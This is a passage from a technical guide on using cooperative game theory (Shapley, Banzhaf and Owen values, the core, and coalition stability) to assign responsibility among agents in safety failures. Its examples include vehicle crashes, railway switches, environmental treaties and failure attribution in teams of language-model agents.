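If C and D form a group and A and B each stand alone, the Owen values on the power line with fixed actions are 2/3 for A, 1/6 for B, and 1/12 each for C and D. B's share falls from 1/4 to 1/6 because C and D now arrive together, so B can no longer be pivotal by arriving between them. If the modeller instead treated C and D as one agent, that agent would have a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/6, but the index would not show C's share of it.

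Naudot and colleagues recommend merging agents only when the group is a real operating unit. They also warn against comparing scores from different groupings, since each grouping defines a different game.

Sometimes the operator cannot choose who complies and needs to know only how much one more complier would help. The guide measures this as the average value of coalitions of one size minus the average for the next size down. With fixed actions, the first four members add 1/4, 7/12, 1/6 and 0 respectively, so an operator who recruits customers at random gains most from the second one. In the worst case, the whole gain comes from the third.

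### Estimating an index by sampling

Forty agents have about a trillion coalitions, so for large groups the modeller usually has to estimate. Bachrach and colleagues describe a method that needs only a way to test whether a coalition suffices. To estimate agent i's Banzhaf measure:

1. Toss a fair coin for each of the other agents to decide whether it is in the coalition.
2. Test the coalition with i and without i, and record whether i is decisive.
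3. Repeat this k times. The estimate is the share of samples in which i was decisive.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the estimate misses the true value by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2kε²). To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to take

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) requires k = 18,445 samples. The formula does not include the number of agents, but halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples.

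For 95% confidence that the estimates for all n agents are right simultaneously, Bachrach and colleagues replace δ with δ/n. Twenty agents then need 33,424 samples each. At two tests per sample, that is about 1.34 million tests, more than testing every coalition once. Sampling each agent separately therefore makes sense only for larger groups or when a larger error is acceptable.

The same bound holds for the Shapley-Shubik index if the modeller samples random orders of the agents instead of coalitions. This can take far fewer tests, because each order provides a sample for every agent. If adding members never makes a successful coalition fail, the modeller can find the pivotal agent by testing the first half of the order and then repeatedly halving the part that contains that agent. Five tests per order are enough for twenty agents, so 33,424 orders take at most 167,120 tests. Forty agents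 need 36,889 orders and six tests for each, or about 221,000 tests.

These sample sizes can be larger than necessary. Bachrach and colleagues tried the method on random voting games small enough to solve exactly. In games with 12 players, they reached the required accuracy with between 19% and 44% of the prescribed samples, and often with about a quarter. A safety model may behave differently from a voting game, so the full number is safer when tests require few resources.

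The modeller can also rank agents by their estimates. If no two agents' error intervals overlap, the ranking is correct with at least the stated confidence. If two intervals overlap, the modeller can take more samples for those agents or report a tie.

For graded values, the number of samples needed depends on the range of possible contributions. *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives the bound for contributions between −R and R, from which it follows that k ≥ 2R² ln(2/δ)/ε². When the value is a probability and a member may lower it, R is 1, and the earlier example needs 73,778 samples instead of 18,445. The modeller can estimate a contribution without knowing each probability exactly, by simulating one run with the agent and one without it and scoring each run 1 if safe and 0 if not. The difference between the two scores is correct on average and stays within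 the same range.

Newer methods use each tested coalition to improve the estimates for all agents. *Adalina* (2026), for example, bounds the combined error of the estimates in terms of the total number of tests. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits a simple model of v to the tested coalitions and uses it to improve the sampling estimate. With 10 to 640 tests per agent, a version based on decision trees could reduce the error by several orders of magnitude compared with the best earlier method. Its accuracy depended on how well the trees approximated v, so a modeller should first check the fit on coalitions not used to build the trees.

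No sampling method is good at finding rare swings. If all twenty agents must comply, each has a veto but is decisive in only one of 524,288 coalitions, and 18,445 samples have a 96.5% chance of missing that one. The resulting estimate of 0 would be within the permitted error of 0.01 but dangerous to act on. Sampling orders avoids the problem here because each agent is pivotal in one out of twenty orders. Testing directly for vetoes also avoids it.

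### Placing monitors and backups

An index is most useful for deciding where to direct limited effort. Szajowski and Średnicka mention its use in planning maintenance, stocking spare parts and choosing the order in which to check components after a breakdown. On the power line with fixed actions and 90% compliance, a backup that raises A's reliability to 99% increases the probability that the line holds by 0.98 percentage points. The same backup would add 0.89 points for B and only 0.08 for C or D.

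Each gain depends on which backups are already in place. Once A has its backup, B is decisive only about 1% of the time, and a backup for B adds 0.09 points. The operator should therefore recalculate the gains after each purchase instead of working down the original list.

An index averages over coalitions that might form, so it can be a poor guide to how much an agent matters in the coalition that did form. Suppose B and D are the only agents that have agreed to throttle. If D stops, the load rises to 11 and the line fails, so D is as necessary as B, although it has only a tenth of the swings and a twelfth of the pivotal positions. If A, B and C have agreed instead, A can leave without causing an overload, despite having the highest index. Once the operator knows who is complying, the figure to monitor is v(S) − v(S without i) for each member i of the actual coalition S.

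For the same reason, an index does not measure an agent's responsibility for a past failure. It also does not measure how much the agent gives up by complying. C and D have equal indices on the power line with fixed actions, but C gives up 2 units when it throttles and D gives up only 1.

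## Sharing out responsibility after a safety failure

The power indices calculated so far describe possible failures. To divide responsibility for a failure that has happened, an investigator has to build the coalitional game from the record of the accident. Niu and colleagues proposed a score for this in October 2024, called the degree of responsibility. It gives each agent a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1.

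### How the score works

The calculation starts from a record of the joint state and joint action at each stage from 0 to T − 1, ending in an unsafe state.

1. Choose a stage t and a coalition S, and start from the recorded state at that stage.
2. Let the members of S take the actions that minimise the risk of failure, while the outsiders repeat what they did at that stage.
3. From stage t + 1 on, let every agent act safely, including the outsiders. Call the resulting probability of failure r_t(S).
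4. Add the risks over all stages: u(S) = r₀(S) + r₁(S) + … + r_{T−1}(S).
5. Calculate the Shapley value φ_i of each agent in the game u. It is never positive, because an extra member can only lower the risk or leave it unchanged.
6. Divide each agent's value by the total: ψ_i = φ_i / (φ₁ + … + φ_n). This is the degree of responsibility.

The paper's printed formula for step 5 differs from the standard Shapley value. When agent i joins a coalition of s members, the standard weight is 1 / (n · C(n − 1, s)), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The printed weight is 1 / (n · C(n, n − s − 1)), which has n in place of n − 1. With two agents, the standard weights are 1/2 for joining first and 1/2 for joining second, while the printed ones are 1/4 and 1/2.

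Step 6 does not always remove the error. Suppose two cars collide after neither brakes, and car 1's brakes always work but car 2's work only half the time. The standard weights give car 1 a degree of responsibility of 0.75 and car 2 a degree of 0.25, while the printed weights give 0.8 and 0.2. The printed weights are probably a misprint, because Niu and colleagues describe their formula as an average over all orders of joining, and only the standard weights produce that average.

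The junction example with a single chance to brake shows the whole calculation. Each car's brakes fail with probability 0.1, and in the record neither driver braked. The risk is 1 for the empty coalition, 0.1 for either car alone and 0.01 for both. Each car therefore has the value

φ = ½ (0.1 − 1) + ½ (0.01 − 0.1) = −0.495,

and a degree of responsibility of 0.5. If car 2 has no brakes, adding it to a coalition changes nothing. Its degree is then 0, and car 1's is 1.

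### Three simulated crashes

Niu and colleagues rebuilt three crashes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and recorded the ten seconds before each collision. They divided the road into cells one vehicle long and one lane wide, and gave each vehicle at most four actions: straight ahead, ahead to the left, ahead to the right, or stop.

| Crash | Degrees of responsibility | Run time |
|---|---|---|
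| Two cars drive side by side, and car 1 hits a stationary pedestrian | car 1: 1; car 2: 0 | 3.00 s |
| Car 1 makes a U-turn and collides with motorcycle 3, while car 2 drives in the motorcycle's lane | car 1: 0.5; car 2: 0; motorcycle 3: 0.5 | 88.49 s |
| Car 1 leaves a petrol station and merges into the path of truck 2 | car 1: 1; truck 2: 0 | 1.55 s |

The misprint does not affect these figures, because in each crash either one vehicle or two interchangeable vehicles account for the whole change in risk. Niu and colleagues did not compare the scores with human investigators' findings, so the experiments show that the calculation works on small cases but not that it assigns responsibility correctly.

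Some of the zeros follow from how the researchers set up the model. The pedestrian was not an agent in the model, so it could not assign them a share of responsibility. The truck received 0 because its only available action in the model was to continue in its lane. If the truck could have slowed down in time, a model that included this action would have given it a share.

A degree of 0.5 can also mean either that each vehicle could have prevented the crash alone or that both had to act. Niu and colleagues write that the car and the motorcycle needed to cooperate, but also that the car could have waited while the motorcycle acted as recorded. To distinguish the two cases, an investigator should report the risk for each coalition alongside the score.

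Run time grows quickly with the number of joint states and actions. The first crash has 144 joint states and up to 16 joint actions, or up to 2,304 combinations at each stage. The second has 512 joint states and up to 64 joint actions, or up to 32,768 combinations.

### Larger groups

To reduce the number of coalitions, Niu and colleagues first screen the agents one by one. For each agent and stage, they check whether any action would have lowered the risk by at least a chosen threshold if the other agents had repeated their recorded actions. They drop the agents that never had such an action and calculate Shapley values for the rest. If four of twenty agents remain, each Shapley value takes 8 comparisons instead of 524,288. The screening time is proportional to the number of agents.

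This shortcut can miss agents that could have prevented the failure only by acting together. It would drop the two robots that can stop their beam only by braking together, while the full calculation gives each a responsibility of 0.5.

The shares can also be approximated using only agents within k links. An agent's marginal contribution compares two risks at each of T stages, so if each risk is wrong by at most c · γᵏ⁺¹, the agent's Shapley value with standard weights is wrong by at most 2T · c · γᵏ⁺¹. The constant printed in the paper has no factor T. Dividing by the total in step 6 can magnify the error if the total is small.

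### What the sum over stages measures

With more than one stage, the score no longer measures what a coalition could have achieved. Suppose the cars at the junction have two chances to brake and the drivers use neither. The table lists the risks used in the calculation, and its last column gives the true risk if the coalition brakes both times and the other car never brakes.

| Coalition | Risk at the first chance | Risk at the second chance | Sum u | True risk |
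|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 1 |
| {1} | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.01 |
| {1, 2} | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 |

The risks at the first chance are too low because the outsiders brake at the second, yet the sum is ten times too high for car 1 and is not a valid probability for the empty coalition. The degrees of responsibility are still 0.5 each because the cars are interchangeable, but u is not a usable estimate of what either car could have secured.

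The problem takes a different form when every action succeeds with certainty, as in the crash experiments. The risk is 0 for every coalition at an early stage, because the failure would still be averted if everyone acted safely afterwards, and it is 1 for every coalition once the failure is unavoidable. Coalitions therefore differ only at the last stage at which the failure was avoidable. An agent that created the danger earlier is assigned no responsibility unless it could also have helped at that stage.

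If no coalition could have lowered the risk at any recorded stage, step 6 divides zero by zero and the score is undefined. This can happen because the record is too short. For example, a driver may have made the decisive mistake eleven seconds before the collision, when the recording covers only the last ten.

The division in step 6 also hides how much the agents could have done. If car 1's brakes work only 1% of the time and car 2 has no brakes, car 1 has a degree of 1, although braking would have lowered the risk only from 1 to 0.99.

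*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) avoids this by leaving out the division. In its example, neither of two vehicles brakes at a snowy junction. If both had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so the risk would have been 0.12. The method assigns the vehicles 0.64 and 0.24, which add up to 0.88, the amount by which the two together could have lowered the risk. The remaining 0.12 is due to the snow. Niu and colleagues' calculation gives −0.64 and −0.24 before the division, and degrees of 0.73 and 0.27 after it.

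Mu and Najib also compare whole strategies instead of single stages. For the junction with two chances, their method uses the correct risk of 0.01 for a car that brakes alone. But to use it, the investigator must know the other agents' strategies, and a record of one crash contains only their actions.

### A railway accident with four answers

Software developers face a similar problem when a model checker returns a failing run and they have to work out which choices in it mattered. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) divides responsibility for the failure among the system's states, according to the choices available in each.

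Three railway switches illustrate the method. Switch 1 sends a train to switch 2 or switch 3, and that switch sends it either to its destination or onto an unfinished line. In the accident, the train passed switches 1 and 2 and ended up on the unfinished line.

A coalition can change the settings of its own switches. Any other switch that the train passed keeps its recorded setting. But the record contains no setting for switch 3, so the modeller has to assume one. The optimistic version assumes that switch 3 would have sent the train to its destination, and the pessimistic version assumes that it would not. The Shapley values for each version are as follows, with the degrees of Niu and colleagues for comparison:

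| Calculation | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any accident, worst case | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After the accident, optimistic | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| After the accident, pessimistic | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the pessimistic version, switch 3 receives a share of the responsibility for an accident that happened elsewhere, because switch 1 could have helped only if switch 3 had also been set correctly. The degree of responsibility assigns all the responsibility to switch 2 because that switch had the last chance to avert the accident. Neither assumption is necessary if an investigator can find out how switch 3 was set.

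The versions also differ in how hard they are to compute. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) lists the optimistic calculation as solvable in polynomial time for a safety constraint. In the pessimistic version, even deciding whether a state has any responsibility is NP-complete, and calculating its share is #P-complete. The paper also presents an algorithm that narrows down the responsible states step by step and can be several orders of magnitude faster when a large system has few of them. In a case study, the algorithm helped to locate an error in the model of a medical laboratory.

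An agent usually controls many states, so assigning responsibility to agents requires grouping the states by who controls them. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) extends the method in this way.

An alternative to the Shapley value gives an agent the share 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest sufficient coalition that would fail without it. The objection in the 2025 paper is that this ignores how many coalitions need the agent. If a single coalition of three would fail without an agent, that agent gets a larger share than one needed by hundreds of slightly larger coalitions.

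### What the agents knew

An agent may have been able to prevent a failure without having any way of knowing it. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, separate three kinds of responsibility:

- A coalition has forward responsibility if it could have prevented the outcome from the start, whatever the others did.
- It has strategic backward responsibility if, at some point in the recorded run, it could have made sure of preventing the outcome given what its members knew.
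- It has causal backward responsibility if a different strategy would have prevented the outcome, given the strategies that the others actually followed. Its members need not have known this.

In each case, the coalition must also be minimal. The Shapley value then divides the responsibility among the agents.

In one example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, and exactly one of their rifles has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. All ten would have to hold their fire to be sure that the prisoner survives, so each has a strategic share of 1/10. The marksman with the live bullet has the entire causal share. The same distinction applies to ten technicians who each open a valve when only one of the pipes is under pressure.

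Another example shows why recorded actions may not be enough to determine causal shares. Four bystanders arrive one after another at an accident with three victims, and each can help one victim. Only the first helps. If the other three would have refused whatever happened, each of those three has a causal share of 1/3. But if the fourth would have helped after seeing the third help, the third has a share of 2/3, and the second and fourth have 1/6 each. The first calculation treats the outsiders' actions as fixed, and the second treats their policy as fixed. The recorded actions are the same in both cases, so choosing between the calculations requires evidence about how the fourth bystander decides.

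This approach can also leave nobody responsible. Under the forward and strategic definitions, a coalition must be able to prevent the outcome with certainty, and at the junction even two braking cars may fail to stop. Each car therefore has a share of 0, although together they could have lowered the risk from 1 to 0.01. A modeller can avoid this by setting a tolerance above zero, or by using graded values as Mu and Najib do.

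### Blame and the incentive to act safely

A rule for dividing blame can affect how agents behave if they know it in advance. A rule satisfies performance monotonicity if an agent never receives more blame for choosing a policy that produces an equal or better result while the others' policies stay the same. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that no rule can combine this property with three familiar from the power indices: the total blame equals the improvement the agents could have achieved together, interchangeable agents receive equal blame, and an agent that could not have improved any coalition's result receives none.

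The Shapley value has all three familiar properties, so it must lack performance monotonicity. For example, suppose car 1 is speeding towards car 2, whose driver can stay in the lane or pull onto the verge. The risks of a collision are:

| | Car 2 stays in its lane | Car 2 pulls onto the verge |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 speeds | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Car 1 slows down | 0 | 0.3 |

Pulling onto the verge is the safer response to a speeding car. If the cars collide, car 2's Shapley share is 0.05 out of 0.5 (10%) if it stayed in its lane and 0.15 out of 0.4 (37.5%) if it pulled onto the verge. The safer action gets the larger share because the verge would have been the wrong place to be if car 1 had slowed down. The degree of responsibility has the same fault because it uses the same calculation when there is only one stage.

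Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule called average participation. An agent is pivotal if it could improve the result of at least one coalition. For each coalition, the rule divides the improvement that the coalition could have made equally among its pivotal members. It then averages these shares over all non-empty coalitions. In the example, car 2's blame falls from 0.117 to 0.067 when it chooses the verge. The rule guarantees performance monotonicity only when the change of policy leaves the same agents pivotal. It also distributes less blame in total.

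How much less depends on how many agents had to cooperate. In one of their experiments, four agents all choose the wrong action, and at least m of them would have had to choose the right one. The definitions imply the following totals, where 1 is the whole improvement that was possible:

| Agents needed (m) | Each agent's effect alone | Banzhaf measure | Shapley value | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
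| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.07 |

Blaming each agent for what it could have changed alone counts the failure four times when any one of the four agents could have prevented it, and assigns no blame when prevention required two. The Banzhaf measure assigns too much total blame when prevention required two or three. An investigator who has to account for the whole failure will therefore prefer the Shapley value, whose shares add up to the whole. A regulator who wants to encourage safe conduct has a reason to accept the lower total blame that average participation assigns.

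An investigator may also have to estimate the agents' policies from incomplete data. Triantafyllou and colleagues require that no agent receive more blame because of this uncertainty. They call the requirement Blackstone consistency, after William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To meet it, the investigator calculates each agent's blame under every policy that fits the data and reports the lowest figure. The policy that gives the lowest figure can differ between agents, so some of the blame may not be assigned to anyone.

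Their definitions measure average performance under a policy. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) instead applies causal analysis to specific events in a single run, which is closer to what an accident investigator does.

### Failures in teams of language-model agents

In a team of language-model agents, several models, such as a planner, a programmer and a reviewer, divide a task and pass messages to one another. When the team fails, a developer wants to know which agent to fix. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of this work, defines the problem as identifying one responsible agent and the step where it introduced the failure, and notes that the definition can be extended to several causes.

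Naming a single agent works poorly when agents share responsibility. If the programmer makes an error and the reviewer approves it, either could have prevented the failure, and the Shapley value gives each 0.5. A test that accepts only "programmer" marks "reviewer" as wrong.

The simplest approach is to give the log to another language model and ask which agent caused the failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) compared three ways of doing this on a collection of failure logs called Who&When. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, named the right agent most often when it received the whole log at once, but it was better at finding the right step when it worked through the log in parts. All three methods did better than random guessing, but *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls their accuracy low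 and explains that such judges often mistake a symptom for a cause. It proposes combining Shapley values with causal inference instead.

Responsibility is easier to assign among software agents than among drivers because a developer can run the agents again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that repeats one step of a failed run with the same agent, lets the run continue, and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. When several steps interact, the tool uses a Shapley estimate. The paper validates the tool on synthetic cases with a known cause, which does not establish its accuracy on real failures.

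Repeating a step is also different from switching to a safe policy. If an agent makes the same mistake every time, the tool should find little or no effect from repeating its step. A safe policy would have prevented the failure, so a coalitional game would assign the agent a share of the responsibility. A developer can test for such a mistake by replacing the agent's output with a correct one written by hand.

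Exact Shapley values need many such runs. Five agents have 32 coalitions, so if the developer repeats each one twenty times to average out chance, one failure takes 640 runs. Another difficulty, raised in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is that the values come from altered runs rather than the original. An agent contributes partly through the messages that others receive and reuse, so the paper proposes also taking the structure of the original run into account.

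### Contribution, fault and liability

All these scores measure an agent's causal contribution, meaning how much the outcome would have changed if the agent had acted differently. Fault also depends on how the agent should have acted. In the second simulated crash, the car making a U-turn and the motorcycle have equal scores because stopping either one would have helped, but a traffic court would also consider who had the right of way.

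Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their score leaves out the law, accepted norms and the type of vehicle. It also does not yet cover chain collisions, such as when a leading vehicle brakes abruptly and causes a series of crashes. Baier, Funke and Majumdar exclude intent and values, so they avoid the word "blameworthiness". Mu and Najib state that they are not formalising moral responsibility.

A modeller can bring the score closer to fault by having coalition members take the actions that the traffic rules require, rather than those that minimise risk. If the motorcyclist was already obeying the rules, joining the coalition changes nothing, so the motorcycle's share is 0. The car's share is 1 if giving way would have prevented the crash. This version measures how much each agent's rule-breaking contributed, so its usefulness depends on the quality of the rules. For example, it gives no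 share to a driver who kept to the speed limit on ice but could easily have slowed down.

Legal liability depends on further questions, such as whether the harm was foreseeable and whether an employer or manufacturer is liable for what a driver or vehicle did. Legal rules can also differ in how they divide liability for the same conduct. Under the old common-law doctrine of last clear chance, a careless defendant who had the last chance to avoid the harm could be fully liable to a claimant who had also been careless. The degree of responsibility produces a similar result for the railway switches. Most American states now divide damages according to each party's degree of fault, so an investigator there who reports only which party had the last chance would leave out earlier conduct that the court has to consider.

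## Checking whether agents will join the coalition and stay

A coalition that can keep a system safe may never form. The characteristic function gives the level of safety that the members would achieve by adopting the safe policy, but not whether they would want to adopt it. To determine that, the modeller also needs to know how much each agent would lose by adopting the policy and how much that agent values safety.

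### The core and the least core

Suppose the operator of the power line pays 1 for keeping it within its rating, and the four agents have to divide the money. If x_i is agent i's share and N is the coalition of all agents, a division is in the core (no coalition could improve on it by acting alone) when

Σ_{i∈N} x_i = v(N), and Σ_{i∈S} x_i ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

With fixed actions, the minimal sufficient coalitions are {A}, {B, C} and {B, D}. A could protect the line alone and claim the whole payment of 1, so A must receive 1. B and C could do the same, so they must also receive 1 between them. The shares would have to add up to at least 2, so the core is empty.

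In a simple game where nobody's share can be negative, the core is empty whenever no agent has a veto. If some coalition suffices without agent i, its members must receive the whole payment of 1, which leaves nothing for i. If no agent has a veto, every agent's share must therefore be 0, so the shares cannot add up to 1. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of three agents, any two of whom suffice. Each pair must receive at least 1, so the three shares must total at least 1.5, which is more than the payment available. He concludes that independently owned agents in such a system should expect every division to be open to renegotiation.

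The least core lets every coalition other than N receive up to ε less than its value, using the smallest ε that makes a division possible. On the power line, {A, D} and {B, C} both suffice and share no members, so one of them receives at most 1/2, and ε cannot be below 1/2. At ε = 1/2, A needs at least 1/2. B and C together need the other 1/2, which leaves nothing for D. B and D together also need 1/2, which leaves nothing for C. The least core is therefore the single division (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0).

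ε can be interpreted as the value a group loses by breaking away. If any group that left lost at least 1/2 in organising itself, no group would gain by rejecting this division. Under the worst-case assumption, where any three agents suffice, ε is only 1/4 and each agent receives 1/4.

### Outsiders who benefit without paying

In this calculation, A threatens to take over the whole job and collect the money. An operator is more likely to face the opposite problem, where A stops throttling and leaves the job to B and D. A then benefits from a safe line without helping to protect it. The conditions for the core leave out this benefit, because v(S) covers only what S achieves by its own efforts.

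Economists who study environmental treaties face the same difficulty, since a country outside a treaty still benefits from the cleaner air. Chander and Tulkens (2006) note in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* that this literature uses two competing concepts of stability. One is the core, in versions that specify how the remaining countries react when a group leaves. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, describes a version in which the remaining countries abandon the agreement and each pursues its own interest. With suitable payments between countries, this threat is enough to keep all countries in the treaty. Finus objects that such a model does little to explain why real treaties struggle.

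The core of games with temporal goals has a similar weakness. Julian Gutierrez, Sarit Kraus and Michael Wooldridge define this core in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, where each agent's goal is a logical formula about the whole run of the system. A group blocks a plan if it has a joint strategy that makes all its members better off whatever the other agents do. Suppose each agent on the power line wants to draw its usual amount for ever without an overload, and the plan is for all four to throttle. If D went back to 2 units while the others kept throttling, the load would be 5 and D would reach its goal. But D cannot guarantee this, because the others could respond by drawing 6 units each. No larger group can guarantee its members' goals either, so the plan is in the core, even though any one agent could reach its goal by leaving if the others kept throttling.

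### Internal and external stability

The other concept of stability compares each agent's payoff inside the coalition with its payoff outside. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) introduced it for cartels. A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. It is stable if it meets both conditions. Both tests assume that no other agent joins or leaves.

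On the power line with fixed actions, let throttling cost A, B, C and D 4, 3, 2 and 1, the units they give up, and let a safe line be worth 5 to each. The payoffs are:

| Coalition | A | B | C | D | Who would gain by moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A, by joining |
| {A} | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | nobody |
| {B, C} | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | nobody |
| {B, D} | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | nobody |
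| all four | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | anybody, by leaving |

The only stable coalitions are {A}, {B, C} and {B, D}. In any other sufficient coalition, at least one member can leave and avoid throttling without endangering the line. In an insufficient coalition, the members throttle without protecting the line.

A stable coalition here has no spare members, so it gives the designer no margin of safety, and the line fails as soon as one member breaks down. The same problem affects a coalition designed for the worst case. If the operator recruits B, C and D in case A draws 6 units, but C and D expect A to draw its usual 5, each can see that the line would survive if it alone left.

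Stability also does not determine which coalition forms. A gets 1 if it protects the line and 5 if B and D do, so A has a reason to wait for them, B has a reason to wait for A, and the line is overloaded while they wait.

If safety is worth only 3.5 to each agent, {A} is no longer stable, because A would lose 4 by throttling and gain only 3.5. The coalitions {B, C} and {B, D} remain stable, but the empty coalition is also stable because no agent gains by throttling alone. Yet if B and D throttled together, B would gain 0.5 and D would gain 2.5. Checking one agent at a time does not reveal this, so the modeller should also check whether any group would gain by joining together.

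### Cartels and environmental treaties

D'Aspremont and colleagues model a cartel whose members hold back production to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell as much as they like at that price, and always earn more than the members. D'Aspremont and colleagues quote the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1950 that the promoter of a merger can expect almost every encouragement from each firm "except participation".

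Even so, d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that a finite number of identical firms always has a stable cartel. The proof starts with a cartel of one firm, which earns at least as much as it would under competition, and adds an outsider whenever one would gain by joining. Each larger cartel is internally stable, because the newcomer gained by entering and all the firms are alike. The process ends when no outsider would gain by joining or none is left. The proof does not apply to a safety constraint with a threshold, because the first member may contribute too little to reach the threshold and so get nothing in return. On the power line, the process never starts when safety is worth 3.5.

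In their numerical example, the only stable cartel has three members whenever there are more than three firms. With ten firms, each earns 0.1250 under competition. In a cartel of three, a member earns 0.1279 and an outsider 0.1308. A member that left would earn 0.1275, and an outsider that joined would earn 0.1302, so no firm gains by switching. In a cartel of all ten, each firm would earn 0.1667, but a firm that left would earn 0.1965.

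*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studied treaties that no third party can enforce, and found that they can do little when many countries share the resource. To see why, consider a simple model in which each unit of pollution that a country abates is worth 1 to every country, and abating q units costs q²/2. A country acting alone abates 1 unit. In a treaty with k members, each abates k units, because the members count one another's benefits. A country that leaves saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs but loses 2(k − 1) in benefits, because both it and the remaining members abate less. A country therefore gains by leaving whenever k is greater than 3.

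With 100 countries, a treaty among three raises total abatement from 100 to 106 units, while a treaty among all 100 would raise it to 10,000. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* confirms that a stable treaty in this literature's basic model has at most three members, as long as emissions stay positive. It reports that stable treaties may be much larger if countries trade and the signatories set their policies first.

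The limit does not apply to every safety constraint. In the treaty model, a departure makes the air slightly dirtier, but when a constraint has a sharp threshold, an agent that leaves can lose all of its safety. If a constraint requires all twenty agents to cooperate, the coalition of twenty is stable as long as safety is worth more to each agent than the effort it contributes. The empty coalition is also stable in this case.

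### Compliance as a game

*Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) applies the same reasoning to a system of prohibitions. Each agent decides whether to comply before the system starts. The modeller deletes the forbidden transitions of the agents that comply, then finds the highest goal each agent achieves on its own ranked list.

In their example, two agents share one resource, and whoever holds it can keep it or hand it over. A rule forbids keeping it. Each agent's goals run from level 0 to level 8, where it always has the resource. Without the rule, both reach level 4, at which it always remains possible to get the resource back. If both comply, each reaches level 6 and is certain to get it again and again. If only one complies, the other reaches level 7 and the complier stays at 4. The gains over having no rule are:

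| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| Agent 1 does not | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both agents benefit if both comply, but each does even better by breaking the rule while the other complies, so mutual compliance is not an equilibrium. The game differs slightly from a prisoner's dilemma because a lone complier is no worse off than if neither complied. The outcomes where only one agent complies are therefore equilibria, as is the outcome where neither does.

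The numbers rank each agent's outcomes separately. Adding or comparing the two agents' gains is meaningless in this model, so the table cannot show how large a payment would persuade either agent to comply.

Testing whether universal compliance with a given rule is an equilibrium takes time polynomial in the size of the model. The modeller evaluates the goals with everyone complying, then once more for each agent with that agent's prohibitions lifted. Deciding whether any nonempty rule passes this test is NP-complete, even for two agents.

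Agents' willingness to comply also depends on the kind of goals they have. If all their goals must hold on every path, as "never unsafe" must, monotonicity ensures that complying never harms those goals, and universal compliance is an equilibrium for any rule. In this model, agents are therefore reluctant to comply only if they have other kinds of goals, such as keeping an option open. A model that gives agents only safety goals will overestimate their willingness to join.

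### Interdependent security and tipping

On the power line, an agent has less reason to throttle once others are doing enough, but in other systems an agent gains more from protecting itself when others do too. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this case with airlines deciding whether to pay for baggage checks. An airline that checks its own bags is still at risk from unchecked bags that arrive from other airlines.

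As an example, take five companies with linked computer networks. Protection costs a company c and stops attacks from the internet, which otherwise succeed with probability p. It does not stop attacks that arrive through a partner. Each unprotected partner passes on an attack with probability q, independently of the others, and a successful attack costs L, which a company can lose only once. If m of its partners are unprotected, protection is worth

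p · (1 − q)ᵐ · L

to the company. The factor (1 − q)ᵐ is the probability that no partner passes on an attack, since protection is useless if one does.

Let p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 1,000 and c = 60. The value of protection is then:

| Unprotected partners | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of protection | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 |

If no company has protection, buying it costs 60 but is worth only 41 to the buyer, so no company buys it. If every company has it, it is worth 100 to each, so no company gives it up. Both situations are equilibria, but each company has an expected loss of about 631 in the first and pays only 60 in the second.

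Two companies can move the group from one equilibrium to the other. If both buy protection, each of the other three has only two unprotected partners, so protection is worth 64 to them and they buy it too. One company is not enough, because protection would still be worth only 51 to the others. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in a more general model also called *Interdependent Security*, call the smallest group that can tip the system this way the minimum critical coalition, and show that it is also the cheapest. In the example, a sponsor could pay one company 20 to protect itself whatever the others do, and a second company 9 to follow. The remaining three would buy protection without payment, and the first two would have no reason to drop theirs.

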